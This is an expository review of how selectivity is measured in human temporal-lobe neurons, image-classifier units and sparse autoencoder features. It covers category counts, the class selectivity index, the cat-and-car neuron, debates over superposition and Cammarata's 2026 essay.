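Visual similarity and similarity of meaning are generally hard to separate, since dogs, for example, resemble cats in both ways. In the face study, Cao and colleagues asked five patients to rate how closely pairs of celebrities were associated and how similar they looked. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. The researchers then tested 62 multiple-identity neurons on two criteria: whether the people a neuron responded to looked unusually similar, and whether they were unusually closely associated.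 Sixteen neurons met only the first criterion, 6 met only the second, 21 met both and 19 met neither. Some neurons therefore seem to follow appearance, but it is unclear whether the 21 that met both criteria follow appearance, association or both.

Recordings from larger groups of cells also suggest that a purely visual account of the region is incomplete. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* reports that visual features predicted the activity of 18% of recording channels in the medial temporal lobe, and features based on meaning predicted the activity of 13%.

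### Replication with other image sets

Cao and colleagues repeated the object experiment with 500 pictures from another public collection, Microsoft COCO, this time in ten categories of 50. They built the map with a different network, AlexNet, and found region coding in 61 of 453 neurons (13.5%).

A stricter test used the 152 neurons recorded with both COCO and ImageNet pictures. For 22 of them, the region found with the COCO pictures also contained ImageNet pictures, and these evoked stronger responses than ImageNet pictures outside it. The difference was small (0.16 standard deviations) and only just significant in a one-sided test (P = 0.04). This is some evidence that a neuron's region carries over to new pictures, but the region predicts the responses poorly.

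A third dataset came from a memory experiment in which patients studied 100 pictures and then tried to recognize 50 of them among 50 new ones. During learning, 116 of 1,162 neurons had a region. Only 30 of those 116 (26%) also had one during recognition, compared with 12% of all neurons, and in 16 of the 30 the two regions overlapped by more than half. During recognition, pictures inside a neuron's learning region evoked stronger responses on average, even when they were new to the patient. The regions therefore contain information about what a neuron responds to, but a count based on one phase may not describe a fixed property of the neuron.

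The fourth dataset used natural scenes. The researchers treated each object or face a patient looked at as a separate stimulus and again found region coding.

### Number and division of categories

If a neuron does respond to a region, its category count depends on how many categories the experimenter has placed there. Suppose the region covers 3% of the feature space and the categories are spread evenly, with each one treated as a point. The expected count is 3% of the number of categories:

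| Categories shown | Region of 1.75% | Region of 3% | Region of 9.64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 30 | 96 |

The first and last columns of results use the smallest and largest regions in the object study. The neuron in the middle column usually responds to none of the categories when there are ten, but looks like a generalist when there are 1,000, although its region and its share of the categories haven't changed.

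An even spread of categories combines two changes that an experimenter can make separately, one of which is to show more kinds of object. If the original categories are all animals and the experimenter adds vehicles and tools, a neuron that responds only to dogs still has a count of 1, but it responds to a smaller share of the categories.

The count also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the same things into categories. A neuron that responds only to dogs has a count of one if "dog" is a single category, but its count can rise to 100 if the experimenter splits "dog" into 100 breeds. If dogs are instead part of the category "animal", and two of its ten pictures show dogs, the neuron's average response to the category is a fifth of its response to a dog. That average may fall below the threshold, which would make the count zero.

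Real category lists mix these levels. The 50 ImageNet categories include "sugar maple", a single tree species, as well as "equipment" and "collection". They also include "dog" and "young mammal", so a neuron that responds to puppies could easily have a count of 2.

### Number of images and the threshold

More pictures per category make a real preference easier to detect. The single-category neuron that passed the analysis of variance 23% of the time with 50 categories of ten pictures each would pass more than 99% of the time with ten categories of 50 pictures each, although both designs use 500 pictures. If a larger share of neurons count as selective in the second design, the reason could therefore be better detection.

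More pictures also make it easier to see that a neuron responds to only part of a category, which Cao and colleagues found particularly clear in the COCO data. But their effect on the number of categories counted depends on the counting rule. If a category counts when at least one of its pictures falls in a region, adding pictures can raise the total but never lower it. For example, if pictures from 50 categories were scattered at random, a region containing 4.3% of them would include at least one picture from about 18 categories if each category had ten pictures, and from about 44 if each had 50.

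Researchers can also use the available time to repeat pictures. Reber and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed patients each of 100 pictures ten times. The pictures came from ten categories, and 785 of 4,917 units responded to at least one picture. Repetition reduces the effect of noise, but patients see fewer categories or fewer examples of each.

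The threshold affects the count in a different way, because it makes strong tuning look like broad tuning. Suppose a neuron's response forms a bell-shaped hill on the map, with its peak A standard deviations above baseline and a width of s. The area where the response exceeds a threshold t is

area = 2πs² ln(A/t)

If a neuron's peak response A is 6 and eight categories exceed a threshold of 1.5, raising the threshold to 3 leaves four. A second neuron that is just as broadly tuned but has a peak of only 2 would have about 1.7 categories above the lower threshold, so it might be mistaken for a neuron that responds to a single category.

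As with response fractions, changing the threshold can change the counts without changing the result of a comparison. In *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, varying the threshold on a selectivity index between 0.07 and 0.20 changed the share of category-selective cells but not the qualitative conclusions. *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization* applies a much stricter rule to recordings from 483 neurons in monkeys. A neuron's average response to one category had to be more than twice its response to any other, and more than five neurons had to qualify for the same category. Only neurons that preferred animals met both conditions. This rule can't identify neurons selective for multiple categories, because a neuron can't respond to each of two categories more than twice as strongly as to the other.

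### The 2026 follow-up

*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports regions containing two to three times as many categories as in the 2025 study. Both studies used ten pictures from each of the same 50 ImageNet categories, with the same settings for smoothing and minimum region size, and differed mainly in the map they used.

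| | 2025 study | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons tested | 874 | 928 |
| Region-coding neurons | 89 (10.2%) | 106 (11.4%) |
| Categories per region | 5.45 | 10 to 15 |
| Pictures per region | 21.5 | 20 to 30 |
| Share of the map per region | 1.75% to 9.64% | 1.73% to 7.12% |
| Features behind the map | Activations of an image network | Feature directions followed by human visual cortex |
| Method for reducing them to two dimensions | t-SNE | Principal component analysis |

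To build the new map, Cao and colleagues recorded from the fusiform gyrus, a part of the visual cortex that supplies visual information to the amygdala and hippocampus. Each recording channel measured the combined activity of many cells. The researchers identified channels whose activity followed a direction in the feature space of an image network, then used principal component analysis to find the two main dimensions of those directions. The map still depends on the network, but it gives more weight to the features that the human cortex responds to.

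The regions held about the same number of pictures in both studies, so the higher category count means each region contained fewer pictures per category. On average, a region contained about four of the ten pictures from each category represented in it in the 2025 study, and about two in the 2026 study. A region of 25 pictures would cover about three categories if pictures of the same category always lay together, and about 20 if they were scattered at random. The original map was closer to the first case, and the new one lies between the two.

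One would expect this from the change of method. t-SNE tends to produce compact clusters, whereas two principal components leave out much of the variation, so pictures that differ in other ways can end up in the same place.

This step and the brain recordings changed together, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from each. Cao and colleagues report similar 2025 results when they replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis, but a similar number of region-coding neurons wouldn't guarantee a similar number of categories in each region. The sample of neurons also changed. Still, the similar numbers of pictures per region make it unlikely that the neurons in the second study were two or three times less selective.

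In the face study, regions on maps built from later layers of a face-recognition network contained fewer people but more photographs than regions on maps built from earlier layers. Later layers place different photographs of the same person closer together.

### Units of a face-recognition network

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, similarly sorted the units of VGG-16, an artificial network trained to recognize faces, using 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They counted a unit as identity-selective if its responses differed between celebrities at the 1% level in an analysis of variance, and they listed its identities by the same rule as the 2025 face study.

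Every layer had identity-selective units, even the first layers, which detect only simple patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up were enough to distinguish some of the celebrities. A unit can therefore count as identity-selective without representing a person in any ordinary sense.

When the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish a different group of 50 celebrities, the single-identity and multiple-identity units again provided most of the useful information. If each single-identity unit had responded only to one of the original celebrities, it would not have helped tell the new ones apart. The label "single-identity" therefore applies only to the 50 people tested, and with a larger set, many of the units would probably have responded to more people.

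In two of the later layers, 24.9% and 36.5% of multiple-identity units responded to celebrities who were neighbours on a map of facial features. On maps from the same two layers, the corresponding shares of human multiple-identity neurons in the 2025 face study were 26% and 29%. The shares are similar, but the network's partly reflect how the maps were made. The researchers built each map from the activations of the same units they then tested, so faces that excite many of those units together tend to be neighbours. They did not use the human neurons to make the maps.

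In an artificial network, unlike in patients, researchers can also remove all units of one class. Removing the single-identity units reduced recognition accuracy about as much as removing a random 10% of all units. Removing the multiple-identity units reduced it less, and removing both classes reduced it about as much as removing a random 30%. These results suggest that each class can largely compensate for the loss of the other. They don't show that an individual single-identity unit matters more than an individual multiple-identity unit, because the size of the two classes varies from layer to layer.

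### Uses of category counts

A neuron's category count can predict how useful the neuron is for identifying what a patient saw, even though the count isn't a fixed property of the neuron. Cao and colleagues trained a decoder to classify pictures into the 50 categories. The decoder was more accurate with multiple-category neurons than with single-category neurons, even when the groups were the same size.

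A simple calculation shows why. If a noise-free neuron is on for k of 50 equally common categories and off for the rest, with p = k/50, the information it gives about the category is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0.14 bits for a neuron that responds to one category and 0.47 bits for one that responds to five. A single-category neuron is very informative on the rare occasions when its category appears, but otherwise its response barely narrows down which of the other 49 is present. The advantage of a higher count is specific to this task. A decoder that only has to detect dogs would do better with a neuron that responds to dogs alone than with one that also responds to four other categories.

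The decoding results are weaker evidence that category-selective neurons carry more information than the rest. The researchers selected those neurons using the same 500 responses they later tested the decoder on, so even neurons that passed by chance would appear to help the decoder. This problem affects the comparison between the two selective classes less, because both had passed the same test.

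Single-category neurons also had a larger drop in response from their best category to their second best than multiple-category neurons did, a difference that doesn't depend directly on the count. Multiple-category neurons were isolated from neighbouring cells at least as well in the recordings, so their longer lists of categories probably didn't come from mistaking several single-category neurons for one.

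To describe such differences without a threshold, Cao and colleagues used a depth-of-selectivity index. With r for the average response to each of n categories and r_max for the largest of these, it is

(n − sum of r/r_max) / (n − 1)

The index is 1 if only one category drives the neuron and 0 if all categories drive it equally. It is 0.92 for a neuron that responds equally to five of 50 categories and not to the rest. The neuron that fired at 4 spikes per second for dogs and 2.7 for everything else would score only 0.33. That is easier to interpret than a count of 50 or 1, though subtracting the baseline would raise the score.

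Counts are easiest to compare when the pictures and the rule stay fixed. Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to the network's units and to 667 human neurons, using responses to the same 500 faces. They found that 76 of the neurons (11%) were identity-selective. The later layers of the network had a larger share of single-identity units than the human sample. The choice of celebrities therefore can't explain this difference, but random variation in the neurons' firing might, because each patient saw each photograph only once.

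## Object detectors in image classifiers

An image classifier is an artificial network trained to name the object in a photograph. Researchers disagree about how selective its units are, even though they can record any unit's responses to more than a million pictures, without noise or the time limits of recording from a patient. Different researchers have described units in the same few networks as object detectors, as poor detectors and as responding to a mix of unrelated things. Most recently, researchers have described them as detectors of simple shapes and said that earlier researchers misinterpreted them.

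### The same 806 photographs

The most direct way to compare a classifier with a brain is to show both the same pictures and compute the same statistics. Lehky and colleagues (2011) used kurtosis to measure lifetime and population sparseness in 674 neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex. Population sparseness was higher, mainly because the neurons differed in the range of their firing rates. An earlier study with much less data had found the two equal.

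Lehky and colleagues also examined the upper tails of the distributions. Very strong responses were rare along a row, so they inferred that a neuron's preferred feature is simple enough to appear among a few hundred photographs. Columns had much heavier tails, which they took as a sign that the neurons prefer many different features.

In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) showed approximately the same 806 photographs to two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, and recorded 674 units in each of their last three layers. Population sparseness was similar to the monkeys'. Lifetime sparseness was higher than population sparseness in every layer, whereas in the monkeys it was lower. A few units were active very rarely, while the rest were active less sparsely than average.

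Tripp selected the 674 units with the highest peak activations in each layer to match the size of the monkey sample. Lehky and colleagues kept every cell they could record reliably, regardless of how it responded. Selecting units by peak activation biases the comparison toward the reversed result in two ways.

It raises lifetime sparseness, because units that respond rarely tend to have high peaks. Among on-off units whose responses have the same standard deviation, a unit active on 1% of the images peaks at about 10 standard deviations and has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A unit active on half of the images peaks at 2 standard deviations and has an excess kurtosis of −2.

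Selecting the units with the highest peaks also lowers population sparseness, because it removes the units with a small range. Suppose all 4,096 units in a layer have exponentially distributed responses, but a sixth of them respond five times as strongly as the others. The kurtosis is 6 for each unit's responses across images and about 31 for the responses of all units to one image. The monkey data show the same pattern, with higher kurtosis across units than across images. The 674 units with the highest peaks would all come from the stronger sixth, and among those the kurtosis is about 6 both across images and across units.

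Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the reversal also appeared in the output layer, where 674 units are about two thirds of the 1,000 total. But training gives each output unit one category to detect, so one would expect high lifetime sparseness in that layer anyway.

Noise in the neurons' responses, which artificial units don't have, may also explain part of the difference. Adding normally distributed noise with the same variance as the signal divides kurtosis by four. In the monkey data, noise lowers kurtosis less down a column than along a row, because the variation down a column includes lasting differences between neurons, which make noise a smaller share of the total.

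In *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, Dong and Hu (2016) avoided the selection problem by computing kurtosis for every unit in the last seven layers of a VGG network. They tested the network on the 806 photographs and then on 50,000 from ImageNet. With a few exceptions, its statistics still differed from the monkeys'. In six of the seven layers, a few units had a kurtosis ten to a hundred times the median, so they must respond strongly to very few pictures. The results also changed substantially as the numbers of units and images grew from hundreds to thousands. A sample of 674 units and 806 images is therefore too small to characterise the network, and a sample of that size may also be too small for the monkey cortex.

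Dong and Hu's way of counting units affects any comparison with other work. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image, and they counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, which gives 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 units in one layer. Such a unit responds to a dog only if the dog is in the right place, so it looks more selective than the filter as a whole.

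They also found that dividing each unit's responses by their mean made the columns look much sparser. If an on-off unit is active on a fraction f of the images, this division turns each of its nonzero responses into 1/f. A unit active on one image in a thousand then has a response of 1,000 to that image, while a unit active on half of the images has a response of 2 to each of those. Dividing by the maximum gives both units a response of 1 when they are active.

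### The class selectivity index

Kurtosis can't show whether a unit responds to dogs or to an arbitrary collection of pictures. Work on classifiers therefore often relies on the class selectivity index, which uses the category labels that come with the images:

I = (mean response to the best class − mean response to the rest) / (sum of the two means)

The best class is the one with the highest mean response. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

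Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of 100 images each, and a unit fires at strength 1 on 10% of the images in its best class and on 0.1% of all other images. Its mean activations are 0.1 and 0.001, so the index is 0.099/0.101, or 0.98. But the unit fires on only 10 of the 100 images in its best class, a sensitivity of 10%. It also fires on about 100 of the 99,900 other images, so its precision is about 10/110, or 9%.

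The index is high because it compares two averages, and the second average hides how many other images there are. For an on-off unit and k classes of equal size,

precision = (1 + I) / ((1 + I) + (k − 1)(1 − I))

| Index | Response rate in the best class, relative to the rest | Precision with 10 classes | Precision with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 times | 68% | 1.9% |
| 0.98 | 99 times | 92% | 9.0% |
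| 0.998 | 999 times | 99% | 50% |

An index of 0.9 is therefore quite impressive for a network that sorts handwritten digits but nearly meaningless for one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The formula doesn't include sensitivity, so the index would still be 0.98 if the unit in the example fired on 1% of its best class and 0.01% of the rest.

The index is also sensitive to background activity. If the unit in the example had an extra 0.1 added to every response, the index would fall from 0.98 to 0.33, although the same images would still stand out. For units that never activate, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (Park, 2022) avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. These units then score 0, the same as a unit that responds equally to everything.

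### Monarch butterflies

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet. They ran the network on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the responses to the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 filters in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 units in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7.

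Two of the measures came from earlier claims about selective units. They were the class selectivity index and the precision among the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if this precision, as judged by human raters, exceeded 0.75. Gale and colleagues calculated the precision from the ImageNet labels instead.

By these measures, some units looked very selective. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. But no unit in any of the three layers met Gale and colleagues' definition of a grandmother unit, which is a unit that responds more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside that class.

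They also computed a graded version of that test. Starting from the image that activated a unit most strongly, they counted how many images of the same class came before the first image of another class, and divided that count by the number of images in the class. The highest score in the network was 8%, for a unit that preferred monarch butterflies, which means that at least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

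Another monarch unit, fc6.1199, illustrates the conflict between the measures:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity with the threshold set at those 60 images | 0.05 |
| Monarch images with an activation of exactly zero | 72 of 1,241 |

The class has 1,241 images, so a test on the top 60 covers at most 5% of them. The test is a fair check of what the unit's strongest responses have in common, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to the other 95% of the images.

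Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces precision. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises *informedness*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, with specificity in the medical sense (the share of non-monarch images below the threshold). The best unit reached 0.91, but they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. That figure seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other 720,000 images, or about 65,000, were above the threshold. With 1,241 monarchs, the share of false alarms would be at most about 98%, which still makes the unit a poor detector.

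Gale and colleagues also examined units in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Zhou and colleagues had identified these units as bus detectors by a different method, Network Dissection, which compares the part of the image where a unit is active with the part that people have marked as a bus. A unit counts as a bus detector if the overlap exceeds 4% of the total area the two parts cover, which is about 8% of each part when they are equal in size. The bus units responded more to buses on average, but none met the 0.75 criterion for precision.

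One can object that this standard is too strict, because a network combines many units to reach a decision and no single unit has to separate a class on its own. A unit that finds 8% of the monarchs without a false alarm may be a very good detector of one wing pattern or pose, for which ImageNet has no label. Gale and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than elsewhere. They treat the exact meaning of "object detector" as a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit finds most members of a class and has more hits than false alarms. They accept that a lower standard might be defensible, but think the term implies more than finding 8% of a class without a false alarm.

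In their second experiment, a program generated 100 images that strongly activated a given unit, and at least five participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. More than 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. Even when participants agreed on an object, the unit could respond more strongly on average to a different class. They agreed that one unit's images showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest mean response was "monitor".

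Gale and colleagues contrast these networks with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Bowers and colleagues had found units in those recurrent networks that responded more strongly to every word containing a certain letter than to any word without it. The units appeared only when the network had to hold several words in memory at once. Bowers argues that overlapping patterns would blend together in that situation, whereas a classifier processes only one image at a time. Gale and colleagues concede that the difference might instead arise because the recurrent networks were much smaller.

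### Networks with fewer selective units

Even a poor detector might matter to the network, and researchers can test this by removing it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues removed units ranked by the class selectivity index and found that those with a high index were not especially important for accuracy. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that best activate them, may be misleading.

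Part of this result is unsurprising, given how the index works. A unit that is active on only 10% of the images in its best class can't contribute much to recognising the other 90%. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure of what a selective unit does. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, removing its ability to recognise one of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With ten classes, the loss could be 10 points.

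Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 with results for individual classes. Removing the most selective units tended to impair recognition of the corresponding class more than recognition of the others. The two findings are compatible, since a unit can matter for one class and hardly affect average accuracy across all classes. But a unit that matters most for one class isn't necessarily a detector of that class. For example, removing a unit that responds to orange-and-black wing patterns would also impair recognition of monarchs more than recognition of buses.

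Removing units from a trained network can't show whether it could have learned the task without them. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that directly rewarded or penalised the class selectivity index. Networks pushed towards lower selectivity kept most of their accuracy, and some improved, while networks pushed towards higher selectivity became less accurate.

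This is better evidence than removing units that classifiers don't need class-selective units. Ordinary classifiers may still use the ones they have, since a network trained under a penalty may learn a different solution. The index also varies between ordinary networks. Park found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches of training images both raised it in networks trained on handwritten digits.

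The penalty applied only to selectivity for classes. A unit that detects fur, wheels or diagonal edges responds to many classes, so its class selectivity index is low however precisely it detects that feature. A network could therefore keep the penalty low with units that are highly selective for features that many classes share.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known unit that fits no single class is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

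Interpretability researchers at the time disagreed about whether such networks contain meaningful features. *Curve Detectors* argues that researchers could hope to reverse-engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful, but it accepts that some neurons are not meaningful. The cat and car neuron seemed to be one of these.

The leading explanation was *superposition*. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (here, neurons) by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

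For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two activations. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 2% of the images with a given feature also contain another.

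Interference shrinks as the number of units grows. Two random directions in a space of 800 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.035, so a layer of that size can represent far more than 800 features if few are present at once. Cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same photograph, so they could share a neuron with little interference, and the activity of other neurons would distinguish them.

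A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one feature raises two units equally, and another raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount. Both units respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions without interference.

*Zoom In* offered a second piece of evidence from the same network. A neuron that detected cars passed its signal to a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons and that later layers could recover it from them.

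### A V shape

In October 2026, Cammarata, who previously worked at OpenAI and is now at the AI startup Goodfire, rejected both readings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls informal research and a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

According to him, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, lists other things that activate it, including a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation.

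The mistake came partly from the method of generating images. A program starts with an arbitrary picture and changes it step by step to increase a neuron's activation. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and according to 高, the search tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron responds to something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the search to follow the activations that real images produce. They also looked at the images that suppress the neuron most, as Karantzas and colleagues did for monkey neurons.

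The images that suppress the neuron help show what it computes, but they show less about what it passes to later layers. InceptionV1 sets negative activations to zero, so the neuron's output is the same for a wheel as for any other picture that doesn't activate it.

The V-shape account is plausible, and counting categories would miss it. Cats, cars, foxes and fireboats are four categories, but they could all lie in one region of a space of visual features, like the mixed categories of some neurons in the human amygdala. The account would also explain why some pictures of foxes and flames activate the neuron. A neuron that stored only cat faces and car fronts wouldn't be expected to respond to them.

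But a broad label fits many photographs regardless of what the neuron responds to. Suppose V shapes appear in a fifth of all photographs. A neuron whose activity had nothing to do with V shapes would still have a precision of 20% under this label. And if the real neuron is strongly active on 1% of photographs, its sensitivity can't exceed 5%, because that 1% can include at most a twentieth of the photographs with V shapes.

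Researchers could make the label testable by narrowing it to Vs of a certain size, angle and position. They could then draw such Vs, as the curve detector work did with artificial curves, and compare the neuron's responses to them with its responses to cat faces and car fronts with the V removed. If the neuron still responded to the altered cats but not to the drawn Vs, the original reading would have been right.

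Cammarata also reinterprets the neurons that seemed to detect dogs. His team traced signals through the circuit and removed parts of it, and according to 高, they concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including car fronts and dog faces. The signal then continues to later circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination that was supposed to hide the car feature. He says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no second published case. This reinterpretation weakens the superposition account of InceptionV1 more than the V shape does, because the circuit was meant to show how the network used a feature stored in superposition.

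### Interpretable neurons in the last layer

According to 高, researchers had thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes much of this to the architecture. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are "easily interpretable".

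This figure looks like a flat contradiction of Gale and colleagues, who found that people recognised a common object for only about 3 or 4% of hidden units. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Gale and colleagues | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | An improved InceptionV1 |
| Layers | Last convolutional layer and fc6 | Last layer before the output |
| Images | 100 generated images per unit | Generated images, guided by the activations of real ones |
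| Judges | Five or six volunteers per unit | Cammarata's team |
| What counted | A common object, animal or place | A clear explanation of any kind |
| Share that passed | 4.3% and 3.1% | 99 to 100% |

The difference in what counted as a detector may matter most. Gale and colleagues told their participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfect detector of V shapes would have failed their test.

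The results also depend on who judges the neurons. Someone who has spent months studying a network will find explanations that a volunteer would miss, but will also more easily invent one for a neuron that has none. Outside judges could test each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's response to new photographs, including some that activate it only weakly. This test is necessary because a neuron can have a very recognisable picture and still respond more, on average, to something else, as with the retriever and the monitor in AlexNet.

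Cammarata cautions against reducing a network to a single score. He notes that the share of language model neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one examines and on what one counts as one thing.

The last layer may also be unusually easy to interpret. It feeds the decision between 1,000 classes and has about a thousand neurons, so there is less pressure for each neuron to represent several features. However, the original InceptionV1 had just as many neurons for the same task, and nobody could interpret most of them. The improvement from one network to the other is therefore more convincing than the 99% figure.

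Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from varying the network's size. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should do it more. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them remained legible. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had several neurons for specific cars.

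For neurons that still seem to detect several different things, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends step by step to related things. For example, a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find during training. He reports that they extended to reasonably related things.

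This idea is hard to disprove. Some chain of resemblances connects almost any two pictures, so an explanation found afterwards is weak evidence. Observing a neuron during training is a better test, because the order in which it acquires its responses could contradict the proposed chain.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports widely varied reactions to the essay. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, though his objection concerns the essay's wider claims more than its account of InceptionV1.

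In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of this research was to predict how models behave in situations unlike their training. An explanation that fits every ImageNet photograph could still fail on an X-ray or a cartoon.

InceptionV1 also provides evidence for superposition that doesn't depend on the cat and car neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the range of curves covered by the known single-neuron detectors. They also split some polysemantic neurons into features that each responded to fewer things. Cammarata attributed the disorder in InceptionV1 to design faults that made the later layers overflow, an explanation that doesn't obviously apply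 to these early layers.

The extra curve detectors are not decisive evidence either. If one neuron prefers curves at 0 degrees and another prefers curves at 45 degrees, a mixture of the two could respond best to a curve in between. An autoencoder might list that mixture as a separate feature, even though it would only combine responses to closely related curves. The split neurons are more relevant evidence, but only if their parts turn out to be as unrelated as cats and cars once seemed.

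## Sparse autoencoder features: precision, sensitivity and number of concepts

Measures of sparseness can't show whether each feature of a sparse autoencoder responds to only one thing, because the training method largely determines how sparse the features are. Researchers have therefore measured how often a feature's label fits the text that activates it, how often the feature fails to activate on text that fits the label, and how many concepts the feature responds to.

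### Sparseness set by training

If an autoencoder keeps 100 features active on each token, the mean response fraction is 0.61% for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.15% for one of 65,536, whatever the features mean. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of both sizes on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and set the number of active features to 80 or 160:

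| Active features per token | Mean response fraction, 16,384 features | Mean response fraction, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.49% | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.98% | 0.24% |

The sparsest of these dictionaries is eight times sparser than the densest, and the researchers chose that difference before training began.

Autoencoders that penalise the total activation have no fixed limit on the number of active features, but a stronger penalty has a similar effect. In one such dictionary of 16,384 features, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.012 to 0.015 lowered the average number of active features from about 1,290 to 914.

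Very large dictionaries are extremely sparse for the same reason. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Among the rest, the mean response fraction is at most about 0.003%. This is roughly 200 times lower than the 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated for cells in the human temporal lobe, though the difference mostly reflects the size of the dictionary.

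Even extreme sparseness doesn't guarantee that a unit responds to only one thing. Before turning to autoencoders, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. The text contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, which is lower for better predictions, is

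¾ × ln 3 = 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 = 0.69

The argument that training favours neurons that mix two features applies to models that predict text. Autoencoders instead learn to reconstruct activations, and a neuron devoted to one feature can do that as well as a mixed neuron, or better.

### An Arabic feature

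Bricken and colleagues trained their main autoencoder on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. They chose to study it partly because a computer can recognise the script from its characters, so they could check the label on millions of tokens without human judges.

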